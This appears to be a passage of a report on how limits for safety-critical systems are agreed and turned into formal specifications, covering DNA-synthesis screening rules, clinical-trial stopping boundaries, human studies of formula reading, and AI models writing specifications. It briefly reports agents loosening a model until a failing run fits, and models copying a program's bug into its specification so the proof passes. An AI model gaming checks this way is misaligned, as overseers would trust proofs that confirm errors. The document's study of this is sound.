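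Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain both the list and the method for applying it. If engineers take NIST's answer as the definition of `flagged`, they can write a rule such as:

`G (flagged → (not shipped W cleared))`

`W` means that the statement on its left stays true unless and until the one on its right becomes true. So a supplier may not ship a flagged order until somebody has cleared it. A verifier could check ordering software against this rule today. But the rule is only as good as `flagged`, just as the Warsaw formula depended on `down`.

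People also have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year and their software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. If staff took half an hour to clear each one, they would spend 5,000 hours a year on false alarms. A more sensitive screener might catch more dangerous orders but would probably add to those hours and delay more legitimate research. Even apart from this choice, the policy will create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers, according to Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

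Some funders have proposed numerical goals. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure refers only to companies that screen, both targets could be met with about 72 per cent of all companies identifying these sequences correctly. If it refers to every company, the first target is redundant. The targets also count companies, not orders, although one large supplier may handle more orders than dozens of small ones. The only goal for legitimate customers is that access stay cheap and easy, and it has no number attached.

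Another of these goals is to keep criminals uncertain about how well each supplier screens. This is sensible, but it conflicts with a benefit claimed by Dalrymple and colleagues, that formal guarantees let the public inspect and dispute the assumptions behind them. In biosecurity, some of those assumptions might be visible only to a small group of trusted reviewers, leaving fewer people to notice a mistake.

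Disputes over scope also remain. The policy binds only those who receive federal life-science funding, but two bills in Congress would extend screening to other customers. NIST may not get the funding its duties depend on. Abroad, the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions for selling to the US market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would.

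### Stopping a clinical trial

Clinical trials also involve uncertain harm to people, yet those who run them routinely agree on numbers beforehand. In many large trials, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians examines the results at set points and can recommend stopping. If the committee checked the results five times and recommended stopping whenever one passed the usual 5 per cent test, a treatment with no effect would have about a 14 per cent chance of seeming to help or harm.

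The O'Brien–Fleming boundary corrects for this by demanding very strong evidence early on. Statisticians divide the difference between the two groups by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. The result is called *z*. For five equally spaced looks, the committee considers stopping at look *k* if *z*, ignoring its sign, is at least 2.04 × √(5/*k*):

| Look | Patients with results | Boundary for *z* | Chance of crossing at this look alone, with no real effect |
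|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chances in the last column overlap, and the overall chance of a false finding is 5 per cent.

Suppose a trial plans for 1,000 patients in each group. At the second look, 60 of 400 patients on the old treatment have died, compared with 36 of 400 on the new one. The *z* of 2.61 is below the threshold of 3.23, so the trial continues. At the third look, 90 of 600 patients on the old treatment have died, compared with 54 of 600 on the new one. The *z* is now 3.20, which is above the lower threshold for that look, so the committee can recommend stopping because the new treatment saves lives.

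Between those two looks, 30 patients died on the old treatment and 18 on the new one. A different rule, the Pocock boundary, uses a threshold of 2.41 at all five looks and would have stopped the trial at the second. But because its threshold is still 2.41 at the last look, a trial of the same size is more likely to miss a smaller benefit. Choosing between the two rules means weighing patients in the trial against future patients, which is a value judgement. Unlike in pathogen research, statisticians can calculate the effects of each choice before anyone has to make it.

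The same calculation works for harm, though many committees require less evidence to stop a trial for harm because they don't want to wait for overwhelming evidence that a drug kills people. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. Among patients on two of the drugs, 56 of 730 died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1989. The drugs had improved heartbeat, the substitute measure, but the committee could see that they increased deaths because it was counting those too.

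Several features of trials make agreement feasible. Deaths are easy to count and usually happen soon enough to affect the decision. Random assignment removes much of the need for a world model, because it spreads differences in diet, age or immunity evenly across both groups, apart from chance. Most of the direct risk falls on participants who have consented to it, while a pandemic started by a laboratory would reach people who had not. The committee can also treat the boundary as advice and use its judgement when other evidence conflicts with it.

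The group that has to agree is small as well. If five committee members and two statisticians each spent two days on the stopping rule, they would spend 112 hours in total. They can also choose from standard boundaries that statisticians worked out in the 1970s, much as grid engineers can adopt N-1. These committees may become less common. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH proposed in November 2026 to drop its requirement that every late-stage or multi-site trial have one, and to require a monitoring plan suited to the level of risk in all the clinical research it supports.

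### Properties that are ready to formalise

Today, developers could formalise a trial's stopping rule, the rule that suppliers hold flagged orders, and the new policy's requirement that a laboratory's own DNA synthesiser run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. They could also formalise storage temperature limits for medicines, whose supply chains the SAILS interviews covered. In each case, people have agreed on a procedure or a measurable quantity, and software can observe whether the system complies.

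A screener's accuracy on a fixed set of test sequences is nearly as straightforward, since industry largely accepts the criteria for passing. Its accuracy on sequences unlike those in the test is less straightforward, because biologists can't reliably predict the hazard of every new sequence. A developer could prove that an AI system refuses everything on NIST's list, but not that everything it allows is harmless. The July 2026 policy offers little help in showing harmlessness, because it leaves purely computational research alone unless a listed foreign entity is involved, and so sets no requirement for what an AI system may design.

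An acceptable pandemic risk from research still lacks both an agreed number and an agreed way of estimating whether a laboratory meets it. Engineers can specify parts of the protection instead. High-containment laboratories keep their air pressure lower than the pressure outside, so that air leaks inwards, and a ventilation controller could have to satisfy:

`G (pressure_inside < pressure_outside)`

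This is easy to measure and nobody disputes it. But it doesn't cover a worker who leaves the building with an unnoticed infection, and it can't settle whether the experiment was worth doing.

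## Can people tell whether a formula says what they meant?

After an engineer turns an agreed limit into a formula, the people who agreed on it still have to check that the formula means what they intended. Few researchers have tested how well people can do this. In the existing experiments, people often misjudged even short formulas and tended to accept wrong ones.

### A game of capture the flag

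Supporters of formal methods often say that people can easily interpret formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on people. They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 49 of whom had little or no familiarity with formal methods.

The participants judged plans for a simple game on a grid. A blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting too close to the red players, who never move. Each case combined a map with a specification in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as position. The question was whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. A simplified, invented example is:

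`F[0,20] at_flag & G (distance_to_red > 1)`

This formula requires a robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and always stay more than one square away from the red players. It doesn't guarantee a win, because the robot could reach the flag and stay there. Readers can easily miss this if they imagine a sensible robot.

Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have got 15 right on average.

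Participants did fairly well on the valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right on those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A safety reviewer needs to look for harmful plans instead, because a single one makes the specification unsafe.

The experiment presented specifications as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. So unfamiliar symbols can't be the only problem, and restricted English such as FRET's may help reviewers less than they think. Longer specifications weren't detectably harder either, though none had more than 49 symbols.

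Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness, since people were only slightly more confident when they were right. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores, and the scores of those 13 people varied a lot. If their spread was similar to that of the whole sample, the group's average is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a professional would do.

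The task was also artificial. Participants had no experience of the game, no software to help them and no penalty for approving an unsafe plan. A grid engineer reviewing a frequency limit would know the subject and could spend hours on one formula. But the game was easier than a real review in one respect, because everyone knew exactly what counted as winning. It would be a mistake to apply the 45 per cent figure to real reviews. The tendency to accept is more likely to appear in them, since Siu and colleagues also found signs of it in earlier data on temporal logic, and other researchers had found it among readers of Z, the notation that the Tokeneer team used.

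### Practice and better displays

A follow-up experiment tested whether people judge specifications better if they have to work through examples. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people ten specifications each for a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Some participants had to support their answers by drawing routes for the robot. They needed three routes that obeyed the specification and won the game to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid.

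| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes required, software checks each one | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time but didn't significantly improve accuracy. Each group had only about 15 people after exclusions, so a gain of ten percentage points is still possible. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

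Without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes people drew broke the specification they were checking. But drawing correct routes didn't always help. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to find winning routes, but didn't look for one that obeyed the specification and still lost.

One participant imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and looked for a way to let it get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants, whose jobs involve looking for loopholes, would make better reviewers. That seems promising, but these experiments didn't test it. A single session may also be too short for training to work.

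Few studies of better displays have tested whether people can tell if a formula says what they meant. In *Viverra* (2026), verified notes beside a program helped online workers answer questions about what the program did, but the workers didn't have to decide whether the notes described what anyone wanted. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as reference ones. Ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since the capture-the-flag players preferred a format that didn't help them.

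### Common misreadings

Specialists make mistakes too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

In one study, students and researchers were asked to translate short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas. Of the 29 researchers, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods.

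| Group | Errors when reading formulas | Errors when writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake when people wrote formulas was to leave out "always" (`G`). In the braking rule from the Warsaw example, this would turn `G (down → F[0,2] brake)` into `down → F[0,2] brake`. Without the `G`, the rule applies only at the first moment. If the plane is in the air at that moment, `down` is false and the formula is true, whatever happens on landing.

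Many students also misread "until". In standard temporal logic, `x U y` means that `x` stays true until `y` becomes true, and that `y` does become true eventually. About half of the students in 2021, and nine of the eleven in 2022, overlooked the second part when reading formulas. The rule for flagged DNA orders used the weaker operator `W`, in `not shipped W cleared`, because `U` would require somebody to clear every flagged order eventually, including the dangerous ones. With `U`, a supplier that permanently refused to ship a pathogen's DNA would break the rule.

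Validating a formula also takes more than reading it correctly. The people in these surveys had to say what a formula meant, while the capture-the-flag players had to work out everything it allowed. This difference and the players' lack of training probably explain much of why the players' error rate was 55 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent in the surveys.

Research on Z summarised by Siu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students on a specification course. The students were right about symbols 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent of the time and incomplete operations 63 per cent of the time. The Tokeneer team's claim that customers can learn to read Z in a few days may therefore be true of the symbols but too optimistic about understanding what a specification implies.

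Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, particularly when a formula referred to real things. This complicates Jackson's advice to build formulas from terms that people recognise. Someone who reads `down` may think about a plane on a runway and forget to check how the engineer defined the word. Vinter and colleagues also found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

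### Errors in finished specifications

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clear error rate in *AUXSPEC*. They used AI to write specifications for programming puzzles that already had full English descriptions and test cases. The specifications passed the tests and a review by AI judges. Experts then examined 300 of the puzzles by hand and found errors in 21. An attempt to prove the sample programs correct exposed one more, so 22 of the 300 (7.3 per cent) needed correcting.

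The experts checked the sample programs as well as the specifications, so the error rate for specifications alone may be slightly lower. They may also have missed some errors. Safety properties could easily have a higher error rate, because they seldom come with a complete description to check against.

Expert reviewers sometimes miss errors in specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Automated checks of the whole set of specifications found three that were wrongly labelled and two that were inconsistent, all of which people had missed.

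Errors of this kind also turn up in complete systems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that spread work across several computers. Of the 16 they found, two were in the specifications, three in the verification tools and eleven in the unverified code that connected the proven parts to the network, the disk or other software. They found none in the proven protocols in more than eight months of searching.

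One of the two specification bugs was a missing guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, so the specification allowed a duplicated message to take effect twice. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the paper, says that a specification may guarantee too little or too much.

The number of specification errors among the 16 bugs depends on the definition. The eleven bugs in the connecting code arose because that code didn't behave as the proofs assumed. For example, one system's proof assumed a reliable network, but the system sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In Zave and Jackson's terms, part of E was false. Fonseca and colleagues call such assumptions a "low-level specification". If violations of them count as specification errors, the total rises from two to thirteen. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders*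 (2026) goes further and attributes the bugs in general to the formal specifications and proofs, rather than to the original descriptions of the protocols.

### Twenty properties at once

A real system needs many properties, and a small error rate adds up. If each of 20 properties has a 7.3 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are right is

(1 − 0.073)²⁰ ≈ 0.22

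So there would be a 78 per cent chance of at least one error, and about 1.5 errors on average.

However, errors in the properties are probably not independent. The same engineer usually writes all the properties after talking to the same experts, and several properties may share a definition. In the infusion pump, a mistake in `dose4` would affect every rule that limits the dose. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared mistake makes all 20 properties wrong, and that otherwise each property independently has a 2.4 per cent chance of being wrong. Each property is still wrong about 7.3 per cent of the time, but the chance that all 20 are right rises to about 58 per cent.

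The average number of errors stays at about 1.5 because a single problem can make all the properties wrong at once. Clustered errors may also be more dangerous, since properties meant to back each other up could fail together.

### Ways of checking, and what they cost

Proof checkers can't catch mistakes in a specification, so Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recommends testing specifications as well as reading them. The table gives rough estimates of the effort required for 20 properties. The inputs for the first three rows are guesses, and the fourth row reuses the 250 hours for formalisation from the earlier cost model. That model allowed 80 hours for review.

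| Check | Work | Hours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete cases | 10 per property, 5 minutes to prepare, 2 minutes for each of three people to judge | 37 | Situations nobody thought of |
| Extreme examples from a tool | 3 per property, 10 minutes for each of two people | 20 | Harm that the model doesn't measure |
| Altered specifications | 3 per property, 15 minutes to write, 5 minutes for each of three people to judge | 30 | Errors unlike the planted ones |
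| Second version | Formalisation repeated in full | 250 | Misunderstandings both authors share |
| Red-teaming | One system in one ARIA cycle | About 1,500 | Limits that people should not have accepted |

Some of the best evidence is for showing people concrete cases. Lahiri describes a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time when they also approved or rejected a few test cases, and 40 per cent of the time when they didn't. Drawing routes didn't help in the other experiment, which may be because the players chose their own cases and often picked ones that confirmed what they already thought, whereas the developers were given cases on which rival interpretations disagreed. Software can also work out a formula from a user's answers about such cases, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026),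 so the user never has to read one.

Engineers should rerun every case after each correction, because corrections introduce new errors. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, used AI to revise the written requirements for 15 business programs and then tested the result with 911 questions. Seven rounds of revision raised the share of correct answers from 59 to 89 per cent, but the last round repaired 21 answers and broke 21 others. If each round repairs a share π of the wrong answers and breaks a share *r* of the right ones, the share of correct answers levels off at π / (π + *r*). In the last round on 13 of the programs, π was 37.3 per cent and *r* was 2.9 per cent, which puts that limit at about 93 per cent.

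To validate a specification, engineers need examples that obey it but that people would object to, whereas counterexamples usually show how a system can break it. A tool can't determine what people would object to, but it can search for the most extreme behaviour the formula allows, such as the longest delay between touching the runway and braking. If `down` means "weight on both legs", the tool could return a landing in which the plane rolls along on one leg and never brakes, which a pilot would immediately see as a problem.

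Deliberately altered specifications make it harder to accept a formula by default. An engineer could show a nurse two versions of a dose limit, one missing its `G`, with what each allows, and ask which is right. Siu and colleagues recommend offering such a choice. Planted errors can also be used to measure how well reviewers find mistakes. If reviewers find six of ten planted errors and three real ones, a simple estimate is that there were 3 / 0.6 = 5 real errors, so two remain. The true number is probably higher, because real errors tend to be subtler than planted ones. A test planned in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) includes a specification with one wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory.

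Adding reviewers can make an unsafe formula less likely to be caught if the majority decides. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40 per cent chance of noticing that a formula is unsafe, independently of the others. They would catch the problem only 35 per cent of the time by majority vote. If a single objection were enough to reopen the question, they would catch it 78 per cent of the time, but they would spend more hours on false alarms.

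One way to find errors in a specification is to write a second version separately and check where the two disagree. Wang and colleagues paired each specification with a version a computer could run, then tried to prove that the two were equivalent. This exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 puzzles, about 1 per cent, all of which had passed the earlier checks. But experts who reviewed 300 puzzles found nine errors, or 3 per cent, where both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

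The pipeline derived the second version from the first, so this isn't a fair test of independent authors. But separate authors share mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. To make two specifications more independent, a project would need to repeat the interviews as well as the formalisation, which would take much more than 250 hours.

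ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals divides the work into eight-week cycles. Each cycle has six weeks for building and proving a system, one for an independent red team to try to break it, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team can prepare by watching the work during the first six weeks. ARIA chose this arrangement because a specification may be incomplete or leave out realistic attacks.

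The call allowed £2–3 million for a red team to examine three to five systems at a time until November 2027. With four systems and seven cycles, £2.5 million comes to about £89,000 per system per cycle, or roughly 1,500 hours at £60 an hour. That is more than twice the 650 hours for writing a first specification in the earlier model. But only part of this money pays for checking specifications, because the red team also attacks the software and the proof tools, and some will go to computing.

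Red-teaming suits cybersecurity because a successful attack is hard to dispute. It would work less well for a limit on deaths or power cuts, because an attacker could show that a system exceeds the limit but not that people had chosen the wrong limit. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can keep looking for mistakes after the red team's week ends.

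## How much of the work can AI take over?

AI models can now do much of the writing that a specification requires, and they can search documents and code far faster than people. They are less reliable at writing formulas that match what people asked for, and there is little evidence that they can replace those people. In the earlier cost model, formalisation took only 250 of the 650 hours for a first version, so most of the possible saving depends on whether AI can also shorten the interviews and the review.

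### Finding requirements in documents and code

*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model on plain descriptions of three robot scenarios, such as delivering coffee. The language model extracted requirements from each description, discarded those that the formal model of the robot couldn't express, and translated the rest into logic. The researchers had written 71 requirements by hand as an answer key.

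Of the requirements the AI model extracted, 81.8 per cent matched the answer key at least partly, though another AI model judged the matches. The filter kept 94.2 per cent of the requirements it should have kept, and 77.8 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. The researchers tested each step on correct input, so mistakes in one step couldn't affect the next. In real use the mistakes would accumulate, and if they were independent, about 60 per cent of requirements would get through all three steps (0.818 × 0.942 × 0.778).

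AI has more to work with when the software already exists. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that read a program's code, documents, tests and bug reports and infer properties that should always hold. The agents write these properties and a model of the program in TLA+, a language for specifying systems with many interacting parts. A checker searches the model for a sequence of events that breaks a property, and the agents then try to reproduce the failure in the real program.

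Nobody reviews the specification while Specula runs. A full run took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours, whereas the researchers had earlier spent months specifying individual systems by hand. Across 48 systems they found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68. This is strong evidence that agents can infer useful properties without asking anyone, but the bug count doesn't measure how many important properties the agents missed.

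The agents can also find only what is recorded in the files. In the textbook rule for distributed databases, an entry counts as committed only when most servers have saved it to permanent storage. MongoDB, a widely used database, can be configured to confirm an entry once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster but less durable. The agents found this decision in the revision history and adopted the weaker property, which is the right choice for finding where the code departs from what the developers intended. A hospital that keeps drug records in the database might want the stronger property, but the revision history doesn't record the hospital's needs. Similarly, agents reading the Warsaw plane's software could have learned that it required weight on both legs, but not that this was a poor way to detect a landing in a crosswind.

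When a recorded run of the program didn't fit their model, agents also tended to take the shortcut of loosening the model until it did, for example by letting a server vote for any candidate. Specula catches many such changes by checking the loosened model against the inferred properties. This check works only if those properties are right.

### Translating into logic

How well AI models translate depends heavily on what they are given. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives them correct programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, along with English descriptions and tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) instead gives them programs that might be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues,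 2026) reviews 38 studies and reports a benchmark on translating English into a language for planning problems.

| Source of the result | What the model received | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Faria and colleagues | English, a correct program and tests | 96% |
| Tagliaferro and colleagues | One English requirement at a time | 78% |
| Dantas and colleagues | English only | 25–34% |
| Wang and colleagues | English and a faulty program | 24–26% |

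The tasks and languages differ too, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. But the best result came from the setting where people had already done most of the thinking. The tests contained right answers, and the models could use the verifier's error messages to repair their attempts. Four of the 110 specifications still differed from the experts' versions, and all four matched the program's behavior. One required a search to return the first match in a list because the program did, although the description allowed any match. Adding tests that ought to fail exposed all four errors, and a model then corrected them.

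The faulty programs are a better test of safety work because engineers verify a system when they don't know whether it is right. Wang and colleagues gave three models 903 faulty programs and their English requirements. A faithful specification should make verification fail and reveal the bug. The models wrote a specification that was both valid and faithful for only about a quarter of the programs.

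The faulty program passed verification in 185 of the 2,709 attempts (7 per cent). In 74 of these cases the specification was too weak to reveal the bug, and in the other 111 the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification.

In one example, a correct program counted the cells in a diamond pattern of size *n* by returning 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification requiring the result to equal 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, which the verifier proved at once. If the code had contained a wrong formula, the verifier would have proved a specification copied from it just as easily. When the model also saw the English definition, it wrote a specification describing how the pattern grows layer by layer, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. Across the 500 correct programs, models produced more verified specifications from code alone (22.7 per cent) than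 from code and English together (18.5 per cent). A high rate of successful proofs may therefore mean that a model has copied the code.

Having the model first work out the intended behaviour from the English barely helped on its own, raising the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of revision raised it to 799, still under 30 per cent. Another method, in which a model reasoned about the program in English without writing a formal specification, was better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

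These figures probably understate what current models can do. The researchers switched off the models' thinking mode, and their automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgement. It also left many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications unclassified. Copying a mistake still matters, even if newer models do it less often, because a proof would appear to confirm the copied mistake.

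Models can nevertheless save a trained person a lot of time. Faria and colleagues had seven master's students, each with six weeks' experience of Dafny, write specifications and the annotations needed to prove them. Each student did three tasks with an AI assistant and three by hand. They succeeded in 85.7 per cent of tasks with the assistant and 42.1 per cent without it, and the average time fell from 11.1 to 6.2 minutes. Seven students doing three tasks each should give 21 attempts per condition, but 42.1 per cent corresponds to 8 of 19, so the researchers may have left out two of the unassisted attempts.

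Seven people is a very small sample, though the difference is large. The tasks were also standard exercises, such as sorting a list, with tests that only a correct specification would pass. The students had to formalise a known intention, but they didn't have to find out what anyone wanted.

### Asking the questions

In *Eliciting Specifications* (October 2026), Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues tested whether an AI model writes better specifications if it can ask questions first. They used 189 programming tasks, 108 basic and 81 advanced, and specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

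An "elicitation agent" read the English task, listed the decisions it left open and asked a "developer" up to three or up to ten questions. It then rewrote the task in clearer English, and a model translated that into Lean in one attempt. A specification counted as correct only if it was valid Lean and passed checks that it was neither too strict nor too loose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked and answered all the questions, and four different models wrote the Lean:

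| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

The best result was 65.6 per cent, by GPT-5.6 with three questions, a gain of 6.3 percentage points, or 12 tasks. The model got 24 tasks right that it had previously got wrong, and 12 wrong that it had previously got right. If questions made no difference, a change at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a benefit is suggestive at best. The declines could also be due to chance.

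When Sonnet 4.6 did everything, questions seem to have improved its understanding but led it to write less valid Lean. Without questions, 162 of its specifications were valid Lean, and 70 per cent of those were correct. With up to ten questions, only 145 were valid, but 73 per cent of those were correct. Most of the drop in validity came from the postconditions, the statements of what a result must satisfy. Sonnet 5 lost ten advanced tasks with the larger question budget, again largely because of its postconditions. A more detailed description gives a model more to express, and so more chances to make mistakes.

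Some of the gains may not reflect better understanding either. In two examples, the checker couldn't determine whether the original specification was correct, and the new version was just easier to check.

A larger budget didn't improve the overall result. Before GPT-5.6 wrote its specifications, the agent asked an average of 2.6 questions per task with the smaller budget and 6.9 with the larger one, but the net gain was 12 tasks with either budget. That is about 41 questions for each additional correct specification with the smaller budget and 109 with the larger one, or 41 minutes and almost two hours of a person's time if each answer takes a minute. Allaham and colleagues didn't compare the agent's questions with a fixed list, so it is unclear whether the agent chose them well.

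Most importantly, no human took part in the experiment. A model played the developer, with access to the reference specification, a correct program and the tests. It could answer in up to three sentences of plain English but couldn't quote the reference. A real expert may be busy or inconsistent, or may never have considered the case, as Galois found with its clients. So the experiment tested whether models can use good answers, not whether they can elicit requirements from people. Even though the simulated developer had the reference specification, at least a third of the resulting specifications were wrong.

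### Letting people approve or reject cases

A person may find it easier to judge an example than to answer an open question. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, a research system that checks AI-written code by asking the user to judge examples. The user describes the desired program in English, and a model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder shows the user one test, the user says whether the output is right, and TiCoder discards every candidate that conflicts with the user's answer. It then repeats the process with another test.

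For example, suppose a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might propose that `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` should give `[2,2]`. The user can reject this to show that the result shouldn't contain duplicates, without having to think of the issue first.

To ask as little as possible, TiCoder picks the test that divides the remaining candidates most evenly. If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

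min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

With eight candidates, a test scores 1 if four pass it and 1/7 if seven do. An even split halves the candidates whatever the user says, so three answers can narrow eight candidates down to one, and ten can narrow about a thousand down to one.

In the user study, 15 people each did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. They had to identify the correct program, if there was one, among up to five that AI had suggested. Accuracy was 40 per cent with no help and 84 per cent when people approved or rejected two tests, which is the rise Lahiri describes. When people had to supply the correct output themselves, accuracy was 64 per cent, which was not significantly better than with no help. Approving and rejecting tests also lowered reported mental load from 45 to 28 on a 100-point scale. The differences in time were not significant.

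Nine of the 15 participants came from academia, although Lahiri calls the group professional developers. The candidate programs came from GPT-3.5, which makes cruder mistakes than current models. The researchers put one correct program among the five for each task and chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the others. In practice, every candidate might reflect the same misunderstanding of the task, and then no sequence of answers would lead to a correct program.

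The same loop could work for safety properties. The rule for the infusion pump allowed the pump to slow down for one second and then return to full speed. A model could write a second version that requires the pump to stay slow, find this case where the two versions differ, and show it to a nurse, who could say which behavior is right in seconds without reading a formula.

AI can propose some of these cases from a system's history. Specula's agents noticed that developers of the ScyllaDB database had made repeated, inconsistent patches to the code for a server that loses its vote during a configuration change. The agents investigated and found a new bug that could leave read requests stuck. A new medical device has no such history, so its developers would have to rely more on guide words and on people who know the ward.

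### Who chose the properties of 123 libraries?

Anthropic and Theorem's October 2026 project required very little elicitation. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes.

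The properties came from those tests. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site, the team converted the existing fuzz tests automatically into formal specifications. A fuzz test checks that the program doesn't crash on the inputs it tries. The formal version extends this to every input up to a size limit:

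`for every input x: size(x) < 64 MB → exits_normally(x)`

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crashes, memory errors or failed assertions. Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library, and assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

The people who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen which parts of each library to examine. The work could apply one property to so many libraries because almost everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash. Checking that property is still valuable, and it exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in the widely used library libexpat. But software can satisfy the property and still return the wrong answer, as when an infusion pump delivers ten times the prescribed dose without crashing.

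Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows RFC 1950, the published standard. This property is much more specific, but people had settled it decades ago. They had also settled the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem long before Claude worked on it. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude completed the formal proof largely autonomously in 11 days, whereas mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort in 2024.

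A proof checker verifies the libraries' proofs, which run to about 180 million lines, so people don't need to read them. People still need to check the size limit, the model of the processor and operating system, and the automatic conversion of the tests, and to decide whether the 239 entry points cover how programs use the libraries. The proofs give no guarantee for a program that calls a function the tests never reach.

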